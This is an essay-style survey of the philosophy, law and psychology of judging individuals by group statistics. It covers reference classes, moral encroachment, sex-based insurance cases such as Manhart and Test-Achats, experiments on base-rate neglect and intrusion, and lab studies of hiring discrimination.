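In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly rejects the theory that stereotyping is wrong when it fails to treat people as individuals, however one interprets it. Taken literally, the theory would condemn a doctor for offering a patient a cancer test because the patient is sixty. People who make this complaint may well be objecting to several things at once, such as carelessness with evidence, contempt, and the unfairness of bearing the consequences of what other people do.

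### Which group's figure to use

Everyone belongs to many groups, and the rates for those groups differ. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*.

Suppose an insurer's records show that 100 of 1,000 nineteen-year-old drivers had an accident last year (10%), as did 20 of 1,000 drivers with an advanced driving certificate (2%). A nineteen-year-old with the certificate applies for cover. If 50 of the recorded drivers belong to both groups, anywhere from none to 20 of them may have had an accident, so the rate for people like her could be anything from 0% to 40%. Neither group's rate, nor any average of the two, is a safe guess.

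The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower group fits her better, but its accident rate is less reliable because it covers fewer people. If the insurer finds two accidents among the 50 people, the rate is 4%, but one more accident would make it 6%. Adding her town might leave three people, and adding her type of car might leave none.

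Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects every leading interpretation of probability, not only the one that equates probabilities with frequencies. In his view, conditional probabilities are the basic ones, so the driver has one chance of an accident given her age and another given her certificate, but no single chance that is independent of how she is described.

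This weakens a common defence of group figures, that the decision-maker only followed the numbers, because someone chose to sort drivers by age rather than by certificate. The problem doesn't show that the choice was wrong, though, and it also applies to figures that nobody minds, such as the survival rates doctors quote to patients. Insurers can test which groupings predict claims best, but they still have to decide which groupings to test, and more than one may predict claims well.

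### Whether moral stakes change what one may believe

Some philosophers think that merely believing something about a person because of a group figure can be wrong. Georgi Gardiner discusses a typical example in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018). Someone concludes that a particular woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most of the women there are.

*Moral encroachment* is the view that a belief needs more evidence if it might wrong someone. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger defends a version of it in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations*. Her version concerns accepting a claim, which means ruling out the alternatives and reasoning as if it were true.

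Suppose that 90% of the women at a law firm are assistants, and that the harm of mistaking a lawyer for an assistant is nineteen times the benefit of correctly assuming that a woman is an assistant. A visitor then needs to be 95% sure before making that assumption, and so should ask. The visitor may still believe there is a 90% chance that a woman at the firm is an assistant. Bolinger adds that the same people bear these mistakes repeatedly, since the firm's few female lawyers meet many such visitors.

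Sarah Moss goes further in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), arguing that even an estimate like "90% likely" can fall short of knowledge if the visitor ignores the possibility that this woman is an exception. Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it.

Gardiner defends the opposing view, evidentialism, on which only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. People who judge an individual by a group figure often have poor evidence by ordinary standards, because they treat a percentage as a certainty or overlook other evidence, such as the name on an office door. When the evidence does support the belief, Gardiner thinks that whether it is morally wrong depends on the believer's wider understanding, for instance whether the visitor also assumes that women are suited to assisting.

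Her position has an advantage when the figure is very high. If 99% of the women were assistants, the visitor would meet the 95% threshold, but a woman who was a lawyer would have much the same complaint as before. More evidence of the same kind does not seem to resolve that complaint.

Tamar Gendler thinks that morality and good reasoning can conflict. *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) opens with the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and few of the club's members were. Gendler argues that people in a society divided by race must either fail to absorb true information about how groups differ, which is a failure of knowledge, or absorb it and then work to suppress the associations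 it sets off.

The anecdote supports a less pessimistic conclusion. Franklin pointed out to the woman that all the club's attendants wore uniforms. He was not wearing one, so the chance that he was an attendant was zero, whatever share of the Black men in the building worked there. She had used a base rate after the individual evidence had made it irrelevant, an error known as *base-rate intrusion*. Katherine Puddifoot makes the related reply to Gendler that automatic stereotypes often distort judgment, so avoiding them can serve accuracy as well as fairness. Gendler's dilemma remains when the individual evidence is weak and the group figure does help.

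An accurate group figure can also mislead the person who believes it. Jessie Munton explains in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that someone who believes a statistic also makes assumptions, often unstated, about where and under what conditions it holds, and those assumptions can be wrong. Suppose most of the firm's assistants are women because until recently it hired women for no other job. A visitor who knows the exact percentage but thinks it shows what women are like will misjudge the women at the next firm. Employers who think Coate and Loury's blue workers are naturally less capable make the same mistake.

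*Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* breaks the usual argument for racial profiling into steps. The argument starts from an observed difference in crime rates, infers that the difference will hold among people not yet observed, and then applies a moral principle to reach a policy. Munton shows how the second step can fail even when the observation is correct. But a person who knows exactly how far a figure generalizes and why it arose does not make this error, so any remaining objection has to concern the moral principle.

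### Three court cases

Oklahoma allowed women to buy weak (3.2%) beer at 18, but men only at 21. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the state defended the difference as a road safety measure. Its most relevant figure was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence of alcohol, compared with 0.18% of women. Young men were about eleven times as likely as young women to be arrested, but 98% of them were not.

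Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that "a correlation of 2%" was too weak a link to justify the law. The 2% is actually a rate. With equal numbers of men and women, the correlation between sex and arrest would be about 0.09, which is also weak. Brennan conceded in the same opinion that it is unrealistic to expect judges to be experts in statistical technique.

He also doubted the data. Police might arrest reckless young men but escort their female counterparts home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City had found a much smaller difference, with alcohol in the blood of 14.6% of male drivers under 20 and 11.5% of female ones. None of the studies measured the danger of 3.2% beer specifically. The law also did not stop a young man from drinking beer that a female friend had bought.

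But the loose fit can't be the whole reason for the decision, because the justices left Oklahoma free to set any age limit that was the same for both sexes. A limit of 21 for everyone would have fitted the arrest figures even less well, since it would also have covered young women, almost none of whom had been arrested. Brennan made a further argument that did not depend on the fit. He wrote that if statistics alone decided such matters, states could favour Jews and Italian Catholics, who had the lowest rates of problem drinking.

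In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Department had calculated that its 2,000 female employees would on average live a few years longer than its 10,000 male employees, and nobody disputed this. Men and women received equal monthly pensions, so the average woman's pension cost more, and the Department required women to contribute 14.84% more than men. One woman had paid $18,171.40, including interest, where a comparable man would have paid $12,843.53.

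The Supreme Court ruled for the women. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex, and Justice Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify disadvantaging someone it didn't fit. Many of the women would die younger than the average man, after years of lower take-home pay, and would get no benefit in return.

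Justice Blackmun's objection is hard to answer on those terms. An employer who needs tall workers can measure each woman's height, but no one can tell in advance which women will die early. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, pointed out that insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843.

Stevens had a better argument, which was about the choice of group. In 1973 a white baby could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, but Congress had forbidden employers to classify workers by race as well as by sex. According to an earlier study, a married man of 20 could expect to live to 70.9 and a divorced man to only 60.6, yet unmarried workers routinely subsidized the pensions of married ones. The Department itself charged men and women equally for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer. Stevens wrote that low risks subsidize high risks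 in any group insurance, and that only habit makes one subsidy look less fair than another. He also noted that part of the gap in lifespan might exist because men smoked more, so the tables could not be taken to show the effect of sex alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have believed that the practice was lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) later applied the rule to benefits as well, so employers could no longer offer pensions that paid women less per month for the same contributions.

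The European case concerned ordinary insurance. A 2004 EU directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but let governments make exceptions where accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The statistics cited were that women live longer and that men cause more of the serious traffic accidents. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception, effective 21 December 2012.

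The Council, which represents the member governments, argued that men and women present different risks and so are not in comparable situations. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not question the figures. It answered that the directive itself treated the situations of men and women as comparable, and that an exception without a time limit worked against the directive's purpose. This narrow ground leaves open whether an insurer's use of sex is unfair in itself.

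Kokott (2010), the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had given the broader argument. She accepted that insurers have to rely on group figures, but she considered sex "a kind of substitute criterion" for work, diet, smoking and other habits that insurers find harder to record. She also compared using sex in this way to charging people for health insurance according to their skin colour because it affects the risk of skin cancer.

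Better data would affect these arguments differently. If insurers measured every habit and women still lived longer, sex would no longer be a proxy for something else. The comparison with skin colour would be unaffected, because it concerns a characteristic people cannot choose. The directive already barred insurers from charging women more for the costs of pregnancy, which only women incur, so insurers were not entitled to charge for a difference even when it was certain.

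The European insurers' federation objected that the price differences were based on solid actuarial evidence and that some groups might now pay more, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). Both points can be true without making the ruling wrong, because the insurers were describing what each group costs to insure and the dispute was about who should bear that cost.

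### What is left for statistical literacy

Learning to weigh evidence would help if Parker wrongs Muhammad by ignoring his CV, or if the woman at the club wronged Franklin by ignoring his clothes. Munton's visitor needs to learn how a figure came about, which a lesson on Bayes' rule may not cover. Bolinger's visitor already has the right percentage but needs to learn when to ask.

In the Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization*, a teacher recalls teaching a well-known puzzle about base rates, in which a personality sketch makes a man called Steve sound like a librarian. The teacher explained that even if librarians are twenty times as likely as farmers to fit the sketch, Steve is still more than twice as likely to be a farmer. This is correct if there are more than forty male farmers for every male librarian. The teacher expected students to doubt the arithmetic,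 but one asked whether it was wrong to reason from a gender stereotype at all, and the teacher admits to giving a so-so answer. Psychologists have since tested how many people share that student's unease, and about which groups.

The Department's mortality tables were sound and its managers applied them correctly, so better arithmetic would not have helped the women in Los Angeles. The Department stopped charging women more in January 1975, after the California legislature prohibited it.

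## Laboratory studies of how people use group figures

The puzzle about Steve the librarian comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in the early 1970s that people judge probabilities with a few mental shortcuts. One of their experiments seemed to show that people ignore group figures almost completely. Other psychologists have since found people using group figures that are irrelevant to the question.

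### Engineers and lawyers

In the 1973 experiment, all participants read the same short personality sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that the sketches came at random from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

Suppose a sketch fits 60% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. In the group with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, it fits 42 engineers and 6 lawyers, so the probability that the person is an engineer is about 88%. In the group with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 18 engineers and 14 lawyers, so the probability is about 56%. The odds are 7 to 1 in the first group and 9 to 7 in the second, which is a ratio of 5.44 between the two odds. Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that this ratio is the same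 for every sketch. We can therefore tell that the two sets of participants should have given very different answers without knowing how many engineers really fit a sketch.

Participants gave nearly the same answers whether engineers made up 70% or 30% of the group, which is base-rate neglect. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. When they read a sketch of a man called Dick that contained nothing to distinguish engineers from lawyers, they put the probability that he was an engineer at about 50% for both groups. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by *representativeness*. People replace the question of how likely Dick is to be an engineer with the easier question of how much he resembles one, and the resemblance doesn't depend on how many engineers the group contains.

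### The dispute over the experiment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others objected that the experiment gave participants little reason to use the group sizes. Bayes' rule applies only if someone really drew the sketches at random, and participants had only the researchers' word for that. In ordinary life, the people we judge are not drawn at random. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti, 2023) summarizes evidence that neglect of the group sizes falls considerably when participants watch the random draw or carry it out themselves.

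Another objection is that participants may use a detailed sketch because they assume the researcher gave it to them for a reason. In one experiment, participants relied on the sketch more when they thought a psychologist had written it than when they thought a computer had compiled it. People also give a base rate more weight if they learn it from experience, if it changes from one question to the next, or if they can see how it would cause the outcome. Contrary to the finding about Dick, participants in several later experiments did rely on the base rate when the sketch was uninformative. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people rarely ignore base rates altogether but usually give them too little weight.

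Many later researchers used a simplified version with only one group mix, and counted an answer as wrong if it followed the sketch. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) quote an example in *Biased but in Doubt*. Jo is drawn from a sample of 995 women and 5 men. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go cruising with friends, playing loud music and drinking beer. Most people say that Jo is a man. That is a mistake unless the sketch fits men at least 199 times as often as it fits women, which seems unlikely. But the problem does not give that ratio, so researchers cannot calculate the exact probability or tell how far off an answer is.

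De Neys and colleagues gave 247 students problems like this one and asked how confident they were in each answer. Students were less confident when they followed the sketch against the group sizes than when the two agreed. In an earlier experiment, people who solved such problems aloud hardly ever mentioned the group sizes, so they seem to have sensed a conflict they could not put into words. Thirteen-year-olds showed no such drop in confidence. If adults already half-notice the base rate, a lesson may need to teach them how to use it more than persuade them that it matters.

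### Careful thinkers make smaller errors in one direction

Ferreira and colleagues got the missing figure by asking each of 80 students to estimate what share of engineers, and what share of lawyers, enjoy reading science fiction and writing computer code. They then chose the group sizes for each student so that Bayes' rule, applied to the student's own estimates, gave exactly a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that the person described was an engineer. For example, a student who estimated 90% for engineers and 30% for lawyers might read about a group of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers. The description would fit 9 of the engineers and 27 of the lawyers, so the right answer would be 9 in 36, or 25%.

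The students' average answers were 33% where the rule gave 25%, 47% where it gave 50%, and 56% where it gave 75%. They clearly used the group sizes, but not enough, and they did worst when the group sizes and the description pointed the same way. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that people average the two pieces of information. Suppose 60% of a group are engineers and the description is twice as common among engineers as among lawyers. The description alone would suggest 67%, and combining it with the group sizes gives 75%, higher than either figure. Someone who averages the two figures would say 63%. When the two pieces of information conflict, the right answer lies between them, so averaging produces a smaller error.

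The students also took a *cognitive reflection test*, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

| Correct answers on the reflection test (out of 6) | Average size of error, ignoring direction | Average error, letting high and low cancel |
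|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 22.7 points | −0.7 points |
| 2–4 | 20.3 points | −3.0 points |
| 5–6 | 17.2 points | −11.9 points |

The more reflective students came closer to the right answer on a typical problem, but their errors tended to go in the same direction, while the less reflective students erred both ways and their errors cancelled out. A job applicant facing a single interviewer would prefer a more reflective one, whose error would typically be smaller. A company that pooled many judgments about the same group might do better with less reflective judges, because pooling cancels random errors but not systematic ones.

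Ferreira and colleagues take the negative average as a sign that reflective students gave the base rate slightly too little weight, but the average alone can't show this. An answer that is too low underweights the base rate when engineers are the majority and overweights it when they are the minority, and the average combines both kinds of problem. The evidence for the links to reflection was also weak, with only 80 students and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. It is plausible that careful thinkers still err in a consistent direction, but confirming this would take a larger sample.

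### Male nurses and female doctors

A person who gives base rates too little weight treats members of different groups too much alike. Hiring experiments have found the opposite error, signal neglect. The woman who mistook John Hope Franklin for an attendant made a cruder error, base-rate intrusion, which psychologists at Harvard and MIT studied in 2017 in experiments with 5,138 online participants.

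In their main scenario, a charity chooses which medical professionals to invite to an event based only on their profession, and it is likely to invite doctors and unlikely to invite nurses. Doctors tend to be men and nurses tend to be women, so the charity will invite more men than women. Suppose 70% of the men at a hospital and 30% of the women are doctors, and the charity invites 90% of doctors and 10% of nurses. A man whose job we don't know has a 66% chance of an invitation, and a woman has a 34% chance. But once we know that someone is a nurse, the chance is 10% for either sex. Sex affects the invitation only through the job, so it gives no further information once the job is known, which statisticians call *conditional independence*. The researchers chose this case because accuracy and fairness both require people to ignore sex.

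In the first experiment, 399 participants read either this scenario or one about spoons. Each rated how likely two cases, such as a male nurse and a female nurse, were to receive an invitation, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The third experiment compared people of the same sex in different jobs, and the fourth, with 411 participants, used a reworded scenario.

| Person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 (reworded) |
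|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 3.70 | 3.55 | 4.46 |
| Female nurse | 5.58 | 5.81 | 4.61 |
| Female doctor | 4.36 | 3.82 | 5.51 |
| Male doctor | 6.18 | 6.25 | 5.76 |

In experiment 1, participants rated male nurses almost two points below female nurses, and female doctors almost two points below male doctors. They also rated female nurses above female doctors, although the charity prefers doctors. This is a strange mistake for anyone who understood the scenario, and the ratings look more like judgments of how common female nurses are. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with a comprehension check, and when they used scenarios about race, nationality and age.

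The spoon scenario had the same structure. A factory keeps intact spoons and throws away broken ones, and plastic spoons break more often than metal ones. Participants rated plastic spoons as less likely to be kept, both when they knew the spoon was broken and when they knew it was intact, so people also violate conditional independence when no one's rights are at stake. The pattern differed from the one for gender, where participants rated women lower as doctors and men lower as nurses.

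For experiment 4, the researchers changed the wording in three ways:

- They removed the statement that the charity would invite more men than women, because participants might have assumed that an existing inequality ought to continue.
- They removed the statement that doctors tend to be men and nurses women, because people assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant.
- They described each person as a distinct individual, which made it clear that the job was a known fact and the invitation was what participants had to judge.

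The gap between male and female nurses fell from 1.88 points to 0.15, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance, and the gap between doctors fell from 1.81 to 0.25. Further experiments tested the changes singly and in pairs, which reduced the gaps but did not close them, so all three changes were necessary. Removing the statement about who tends to be a doctor and describing people as individuals seemed to help most. The rewording did not help with the spoons, perhaps because people have a motive to set aside stereotypes about people but no such motive with objects.

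Like the dispute over the engineers, this result shows how strongly people's answers depend on what a researcher mentions. But the researchers doubt that intrusion is mostly a product of the wording, because ordinary conditions resemble experiment 1 more than experiment 4. In everyday life people can see unequal outcomes, they hear group differences mentioned, often in exaggerated form, and they don't always think of a stranger as an individual.

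### Jonathan, Elizabeth and the facts

Cao and Banaji, in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, tested what happens to a stereotype when people learn the truth about a person. They told 574 volunteers that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other a nurse. Most volunteers said the two were equally likely to be the doctor. On a scale from −3 (definitely Jonathan) to 3 (definitely Elizabeth), the average answer was −0.30.

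The volunteers also took an *Implicit Association Test*, which measures how quickly people sort names and words with two keys. A negative score means a person sorts faster when "Jonathan" shares a key with words about doctors than when "Elizabeth" does, and zero means no difference. The average score was −0.43, a large effect. Cao and Banaji interpret the speeds as implicit beliefs. On that reading, the volunteers' implicit beliefs followed the base rate even though they had stated a principle of fairness.

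Some volunteers then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. Their stated answers moved to 2.64, close to the maximum, but their average test score was still −0.20, on Jonathan's side of zero. The same thing happened when the pair were a scientist and an artist named Richard and Jennifer, and when they had invented names, Lapper and Affina, that volunteers could not associate with anyone they had met. When both people were men, Matthew and Benjamin, the test scores ended up on the correct side of zero.

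Cao and Banaji describe implicit beliefs as relatively impervious to facts that contradict a stereotype, but their results also fit a milder description, in which the facts had a small effect. Learning that Elizabeth was the doctor left scores about 0.10 closer to her than irrelevant facts did. In the experiment with two men, learning who was the scientist moved the average score by about as much, from 0.03 to either 0.10 or −0.06. The effect seems to have been similar in both experiments, and large enough to move the average past zero only where it started near zero. Among people whose first score was neutral, Cao and Banaji found that facts about a female doctor still did not move scores past zero towards her. But the test is noisy, and people who score neutral once tend to score closer to the average when they take it again.

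Reaction times also don't show how people would treat Elizabeth. Volunteers who had to say who the doctor was got it right.

### Criticizing others for the same judgment

In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 online participants that a man had performed surgery and a woman had performed surgery. Either could be a nurse, since nurses perform some minor surgery, such as removing skin cancers. About two-thirds of American doctors are men, so Bayes' rule makes the man somewhat more likely to be a doctor. But 93% of participants said that the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then read that a "person X" had said the man was more likely, and rated that statement 2.28 out of 7 on average for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence.

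The disapproval depended on the job. When a man and a woman had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. Their ratings of person X were close to neutral. The share of men among butchers is similar to the share among doctors, so base rates alone cannot explain the difference. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may defend equality more strongly in high-status jobs.

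In another experiment, participants had 30 cents and could give some of it to person X. They gave an average of 4 cents if X had said the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 10 cents if X had said the chances were equal.

Cao and colleagues then asked 896 other people to imagine a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and to estimate the chance that each was the doctor. After learning what one of the two had done, participants estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses do such things. Their average estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor rose from 69% to 86% after they learned that he had performed surgery, and for the woman it rose from 30% to 78%. Bayes' rule applied to their estimates gave 88% for the man and 72% for the woman.

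Cao and colleagues emphasize how close these answers are to the rule. But participants' answers for the man and the woman differed by 8 points, while their own figures implied a difference of 15 or 16. They used the group figure but gave it only about half the effect it should have had. This fits the conclusion from the engineer problems that people underweight base rates without ignoring them.

Finally, 348 people did both tasks. They first judged how likely a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was to be the pilot, and put the chance at 90% for the man and 68% for the woman. After some trivia questions, 79% said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and on average they rated person X below the midpoint. Even those who rated person X most harshly had judged men about 10 points more likely than women to be the pilot.

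Cao and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation than hypocrisy. Both a sexist and a statistician could say what person X said, and participants may have applied a base rate to X as well, thinking that sexists are more common. The format may also matter, because participants who gave numbers learned about only one person's action, whereas those who judged X compared a man and a woman side by side, which makes unequal treatment obvious.

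### Why people exaggerate real differences

The group figures discussed so far have been correct, but people can also misremember them. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) use Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness to model this mathematically. In their model, people most easily recall the types that are more common in a group than in some comparison group, even if those types are rare in both. They therefore overestimate how many of the group's members are of those types.

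In one version of the model, a person multiplies the true share of each type by the ratio of its share in the group to its share in the comparison group, raised to a power θ (theta), and then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

$$\text{believed share}\;\propto\;\text{true share}\times\left(\frac{\text{share in the group}}{\text{share in the comparison group}}\right)^{\theta}$$

At θ = 0 the person remembers the group accurately, and a larger θ means more distortion. Bordalo and colleagues use the age of Florida's residents as an example. The last column below shows the formula's results for θ = 2, a value chosen for illustration.

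| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 18% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 27% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 29% |

People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but in the distorted picture they are the largest. The belief has what psychologists call a kernel of truth, since people over 65 make up a larger share of the population in Florida than in the country as a whole.

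For the two groups with average test scores of 100 and 105 and a standard deviation of 10, the formula moves each believed average away from the other group's by θ times the true gap. At θ = 0.5, a person believes that the averages are 97.5 and 107.5, which doubles the gap from 5 points to 10. Suppose an employer with these beliefs uses a test of reliability 0.6, and two applicants, one from each group, both score 110. The employer would estimate their abilities at 105 and 109. The correct estimates are 106 and 108, so the employer rates the applicants 4 points apart instead of 2, despite using the right formula to estimate ability.

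Bordalo and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about a group depend on the group it is compared with. They used cartoon children in T-shirts, about whom people have no prejudices. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. For some participants, the boys had the same mix of colours. For others, the boys wore blue instead of green, so only girls wore green. Participants could earn money for accurate answers. When the two groups had the same colours, 35% wrongly named the rarer colour as a group's most common one, compared with 46% when the rarer colour was unique to the group. The girls' shirts were identical in both cases, so the comparison with the boys must have caused the difference.

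The effect was modest across four designs of this type with 741 participants. It went in the predicted direction in five of six samples, with an average increase of 9 percentage points. Studies of real stereotypes also have mixed results. Bordalo and colleagues report that people tend to exaggerate differences between age groups and between political parties. They also report that many studies of race and gender found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people underestimate the differences.

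The same model can produce base-rate neglect. Suppose 5% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among those who test positive, 49% are ill. Illness is much more common among them than among people who test negative, so people think of the typical person with a positive result as ill and guess far more than 49%. On this account, people overreact to whatever sets one group apart from another. This leads them to exaggerate differences between groups, and also to read too much into a test result or personality sketch and neglect the base rate. Figures about top performers are a likely source of such exaggeration, because small differences between group averages produce large ratios among top performers.

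### Beliefs that fit together

A stereotype could also be internally consistent without being accurate. In 1978 the psychologists Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt asked people what percentage of Germans are industrious, what percentage of all the world's people are industrious, what percentage of industrious people are German, and what percentage of the world's people are German. By Bayes' rule, someone who gives 45% for the world, 60% for the share of industrious people who are German and 30% for the share of the world that is German should say that 0.60 × 0.45 / 0.30, or 90%, of Germans are industrious. Far less than 30% of the world is German, but the answers would still be consistent with each other. McCauley and Stitt found a correlation of 0.91 between the percentages people gave and the percentages their other answers implied.

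Researchers recently repeated this in three experiments with 2,652 people, eight groups, including lawyers, women and Black people, and an updated list of stereotypes. The correlations were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79. Participants mostly rated stereotypical traits as more common in the group than in the world at large, which supports the idea that stereotypes concern what sets a group apart. For Black people, however, they rated negative stereotypes such as "poor" and "aggressive" as less common than in the world at large, and positive traits as more common. The researchers suspected that participants were trying not to appear prejudiced, but a questionnaire about that motive did not clearly support this.

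These correlations are weaker evidence of good reasoning than they seem. The researchers calculated them from average answers for each trait and group, so individual errors could cancel out, as the less reflective students' errors did. A correlation also stays high if everyone's answers are 20 points too high. People whose beliefs are consistent with one another may still be wrong about all of them, and will then discriminate consistently based on false figures.

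### Answers that cost nothing

In most of these experiments a wrong answer had no consequences. Participants earned perhaps 21 cents for a few minutes' work, and they could express a commitment to equality, at no risk to themselves, by saying that Jonathan and Elizabeth were equally likely to be the doctor. An employer, by contrast, makes worse hires by ignoring a useful group figure and loses good candidates by using a useless one. Cao and colleagues think that paying people for accuracy might make them more willing to accept base rates they find offensive. But payment does not remove every error, since the T-shirt participants stood to earn money and still misremembered the colours.

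Real decision-makers can also gather evidence that participants could not. A patient who wants to know whether Elizabeth is a doctor can ask her. A manager can call a referee or set a second test, but one who relies on a stereotype may not do so. An experiment that fixes the available evidence cannot measure discrimination in who gets these further checks.

How a gap between two probabilities affects treatment also depends on how sure people need to be before they act. Participants thought that a man who had performed surgery was 86% likely to be the doctor, and that a woman who had done so was 78% likely. Someone who needs to be 60% sure before asking for medical advice would ask either of them, while someone who needs to be 80% sure would ask only the man. Ratings on a seven-point scale don't measure how sure people need to be, or whether they need to be equally sure for both sexes.

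## Hiring experiments with a known right answer

Economists have built small artificial labour markets in which they give some participants a test, or simply assign them an ability, and then pay others for picking out the good ones. Since the researchers know how many good candidates each group contains and how often the evidence is misleading, they can use Bayes' rule to work out the best choice in each case. Real employers' choices are harder to judge because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

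### A certificate that employers underrate

The two applicants come from groups that average 100 and 95, and both score 110. If the test's reliability is 0.9, the correct estimates for them are half a point apart. An employer prone to signal neglect, who treats the reliability as 0.5, estimates 105 and 102.5, a gap of 2.5 points, which is five times what it should be.

Signal neglect adds less to discrimination when the test is poor. If the true reliability is 0.18 and the employer reduces it by the same proportion, to 0.1, the gap is 4.5 points instead of the correct 4.1. Signal neglect therefore adds most to discrimination when the test is reliable enough that weighting it correctly would nearly eliminate the gap.

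Pol Campos-Mercade and Friederike Mengel study this error in *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination* (*Management Science*, 2024). In their model, workers belong to one of two groups, one of which has lower average ability. Workers have low, medium or high ability and decide whether to pay for an education. High-ability workers always graduate, low-ability workers never do, and medium-ability workers sometimes do. Employers see whether a worker graduated but not the worker's ability.

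Suppose the stronger group has two high-ability and two medium-ability workers, and the weaker group has two high-ability and two low-ability workers. Everyone with a chance of graduating tries. High-ability workers always succeed, medium-ability workers succeed 80% of the time, and low-ability workers have no chance. Every graduate from the weaker group then has high ability. The stronger group produces an expected 3.6 graduates, of whom 2, or 56%, have high ability. An employer who goes by the group averages prefers the graduate from the stronger group, but one who considers who could have graduated prefers the graduate from the weaker group, because the low-ability workers who lowered that group's average could not graduate.

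Campos-Mercade and Mengel call the second employer naive. They prove that when everyone tries to graduate, naive employers discriminate against the weaker group whenever Bayesian employers would, and in some other cases too. Computing may be a real example. Fewer women than men study it, and people tend to think women are worse at it on average, but there is suggestive evidence that among people who can program, women write better code.

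Naive employers also discourage training. When all employers are naive, workers from the weaker group never train more than equally able workers from the stronger group, and in some equilibria they train less. The employers in Coate and Loury's model discouraged training too, but they interpreted their evidence correctly.

To test the model, Campos-Mercade and Mengel ran 60 rounds of this labour market with 320 participants at the University of Essex in 2019. The groups were two colours, and in each round an employer met one worker of each. The employer saw how many of that round's four workers of each colour had low, medium and high ability, and whether the two candidates had graduated. Education cost a worker £1 and a job paid £8. Employers earned £20, £15 or £10 for a graduate of high, medium or low ability, nothing for a non-graduate, and £8 for hiring nobody.

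Employers understood the basic incentives. When only one candidate had graduated, they hired that candidate at least 94% of the time. When both had graduated, they hired the worker from the weaker group 23% of the time, although Bayesian employers would have done so half the time. Campos-Mercade and Mengel report this shortfall as 52%. When Bayes' rule clearly favoured the weaker group's graduate, employers chose wrongly 62% of the time, and each of these mistakes cost them £1.45 on average, about 9% of their earnings.

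The 52% is partly a product of the design. Campos-Mercade and Mengel chose the mixes of ability so that a Bayesian employer would hire equally often from each group, while a naive employer would always hire from the stronger one. When Bayes' rule also favoured the stronger group, employers hired from the weaker group 7% of the time, so there was little room for excess discrimination. The 52% shows that the error is common and strong, but it can't be applied to real labour markets, where the groups aren't chosen to reveal the error.

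Employers did not improve over the 60 rounds. After each round they learned the ability of the worker they had hired but not of the one they had turned down, so an employer who always hired from the stronger group never learned the abilities of the other group's candidates. The employers who came closest to Bayes' rule scored about the same as the rest on a cognitive reflection test.

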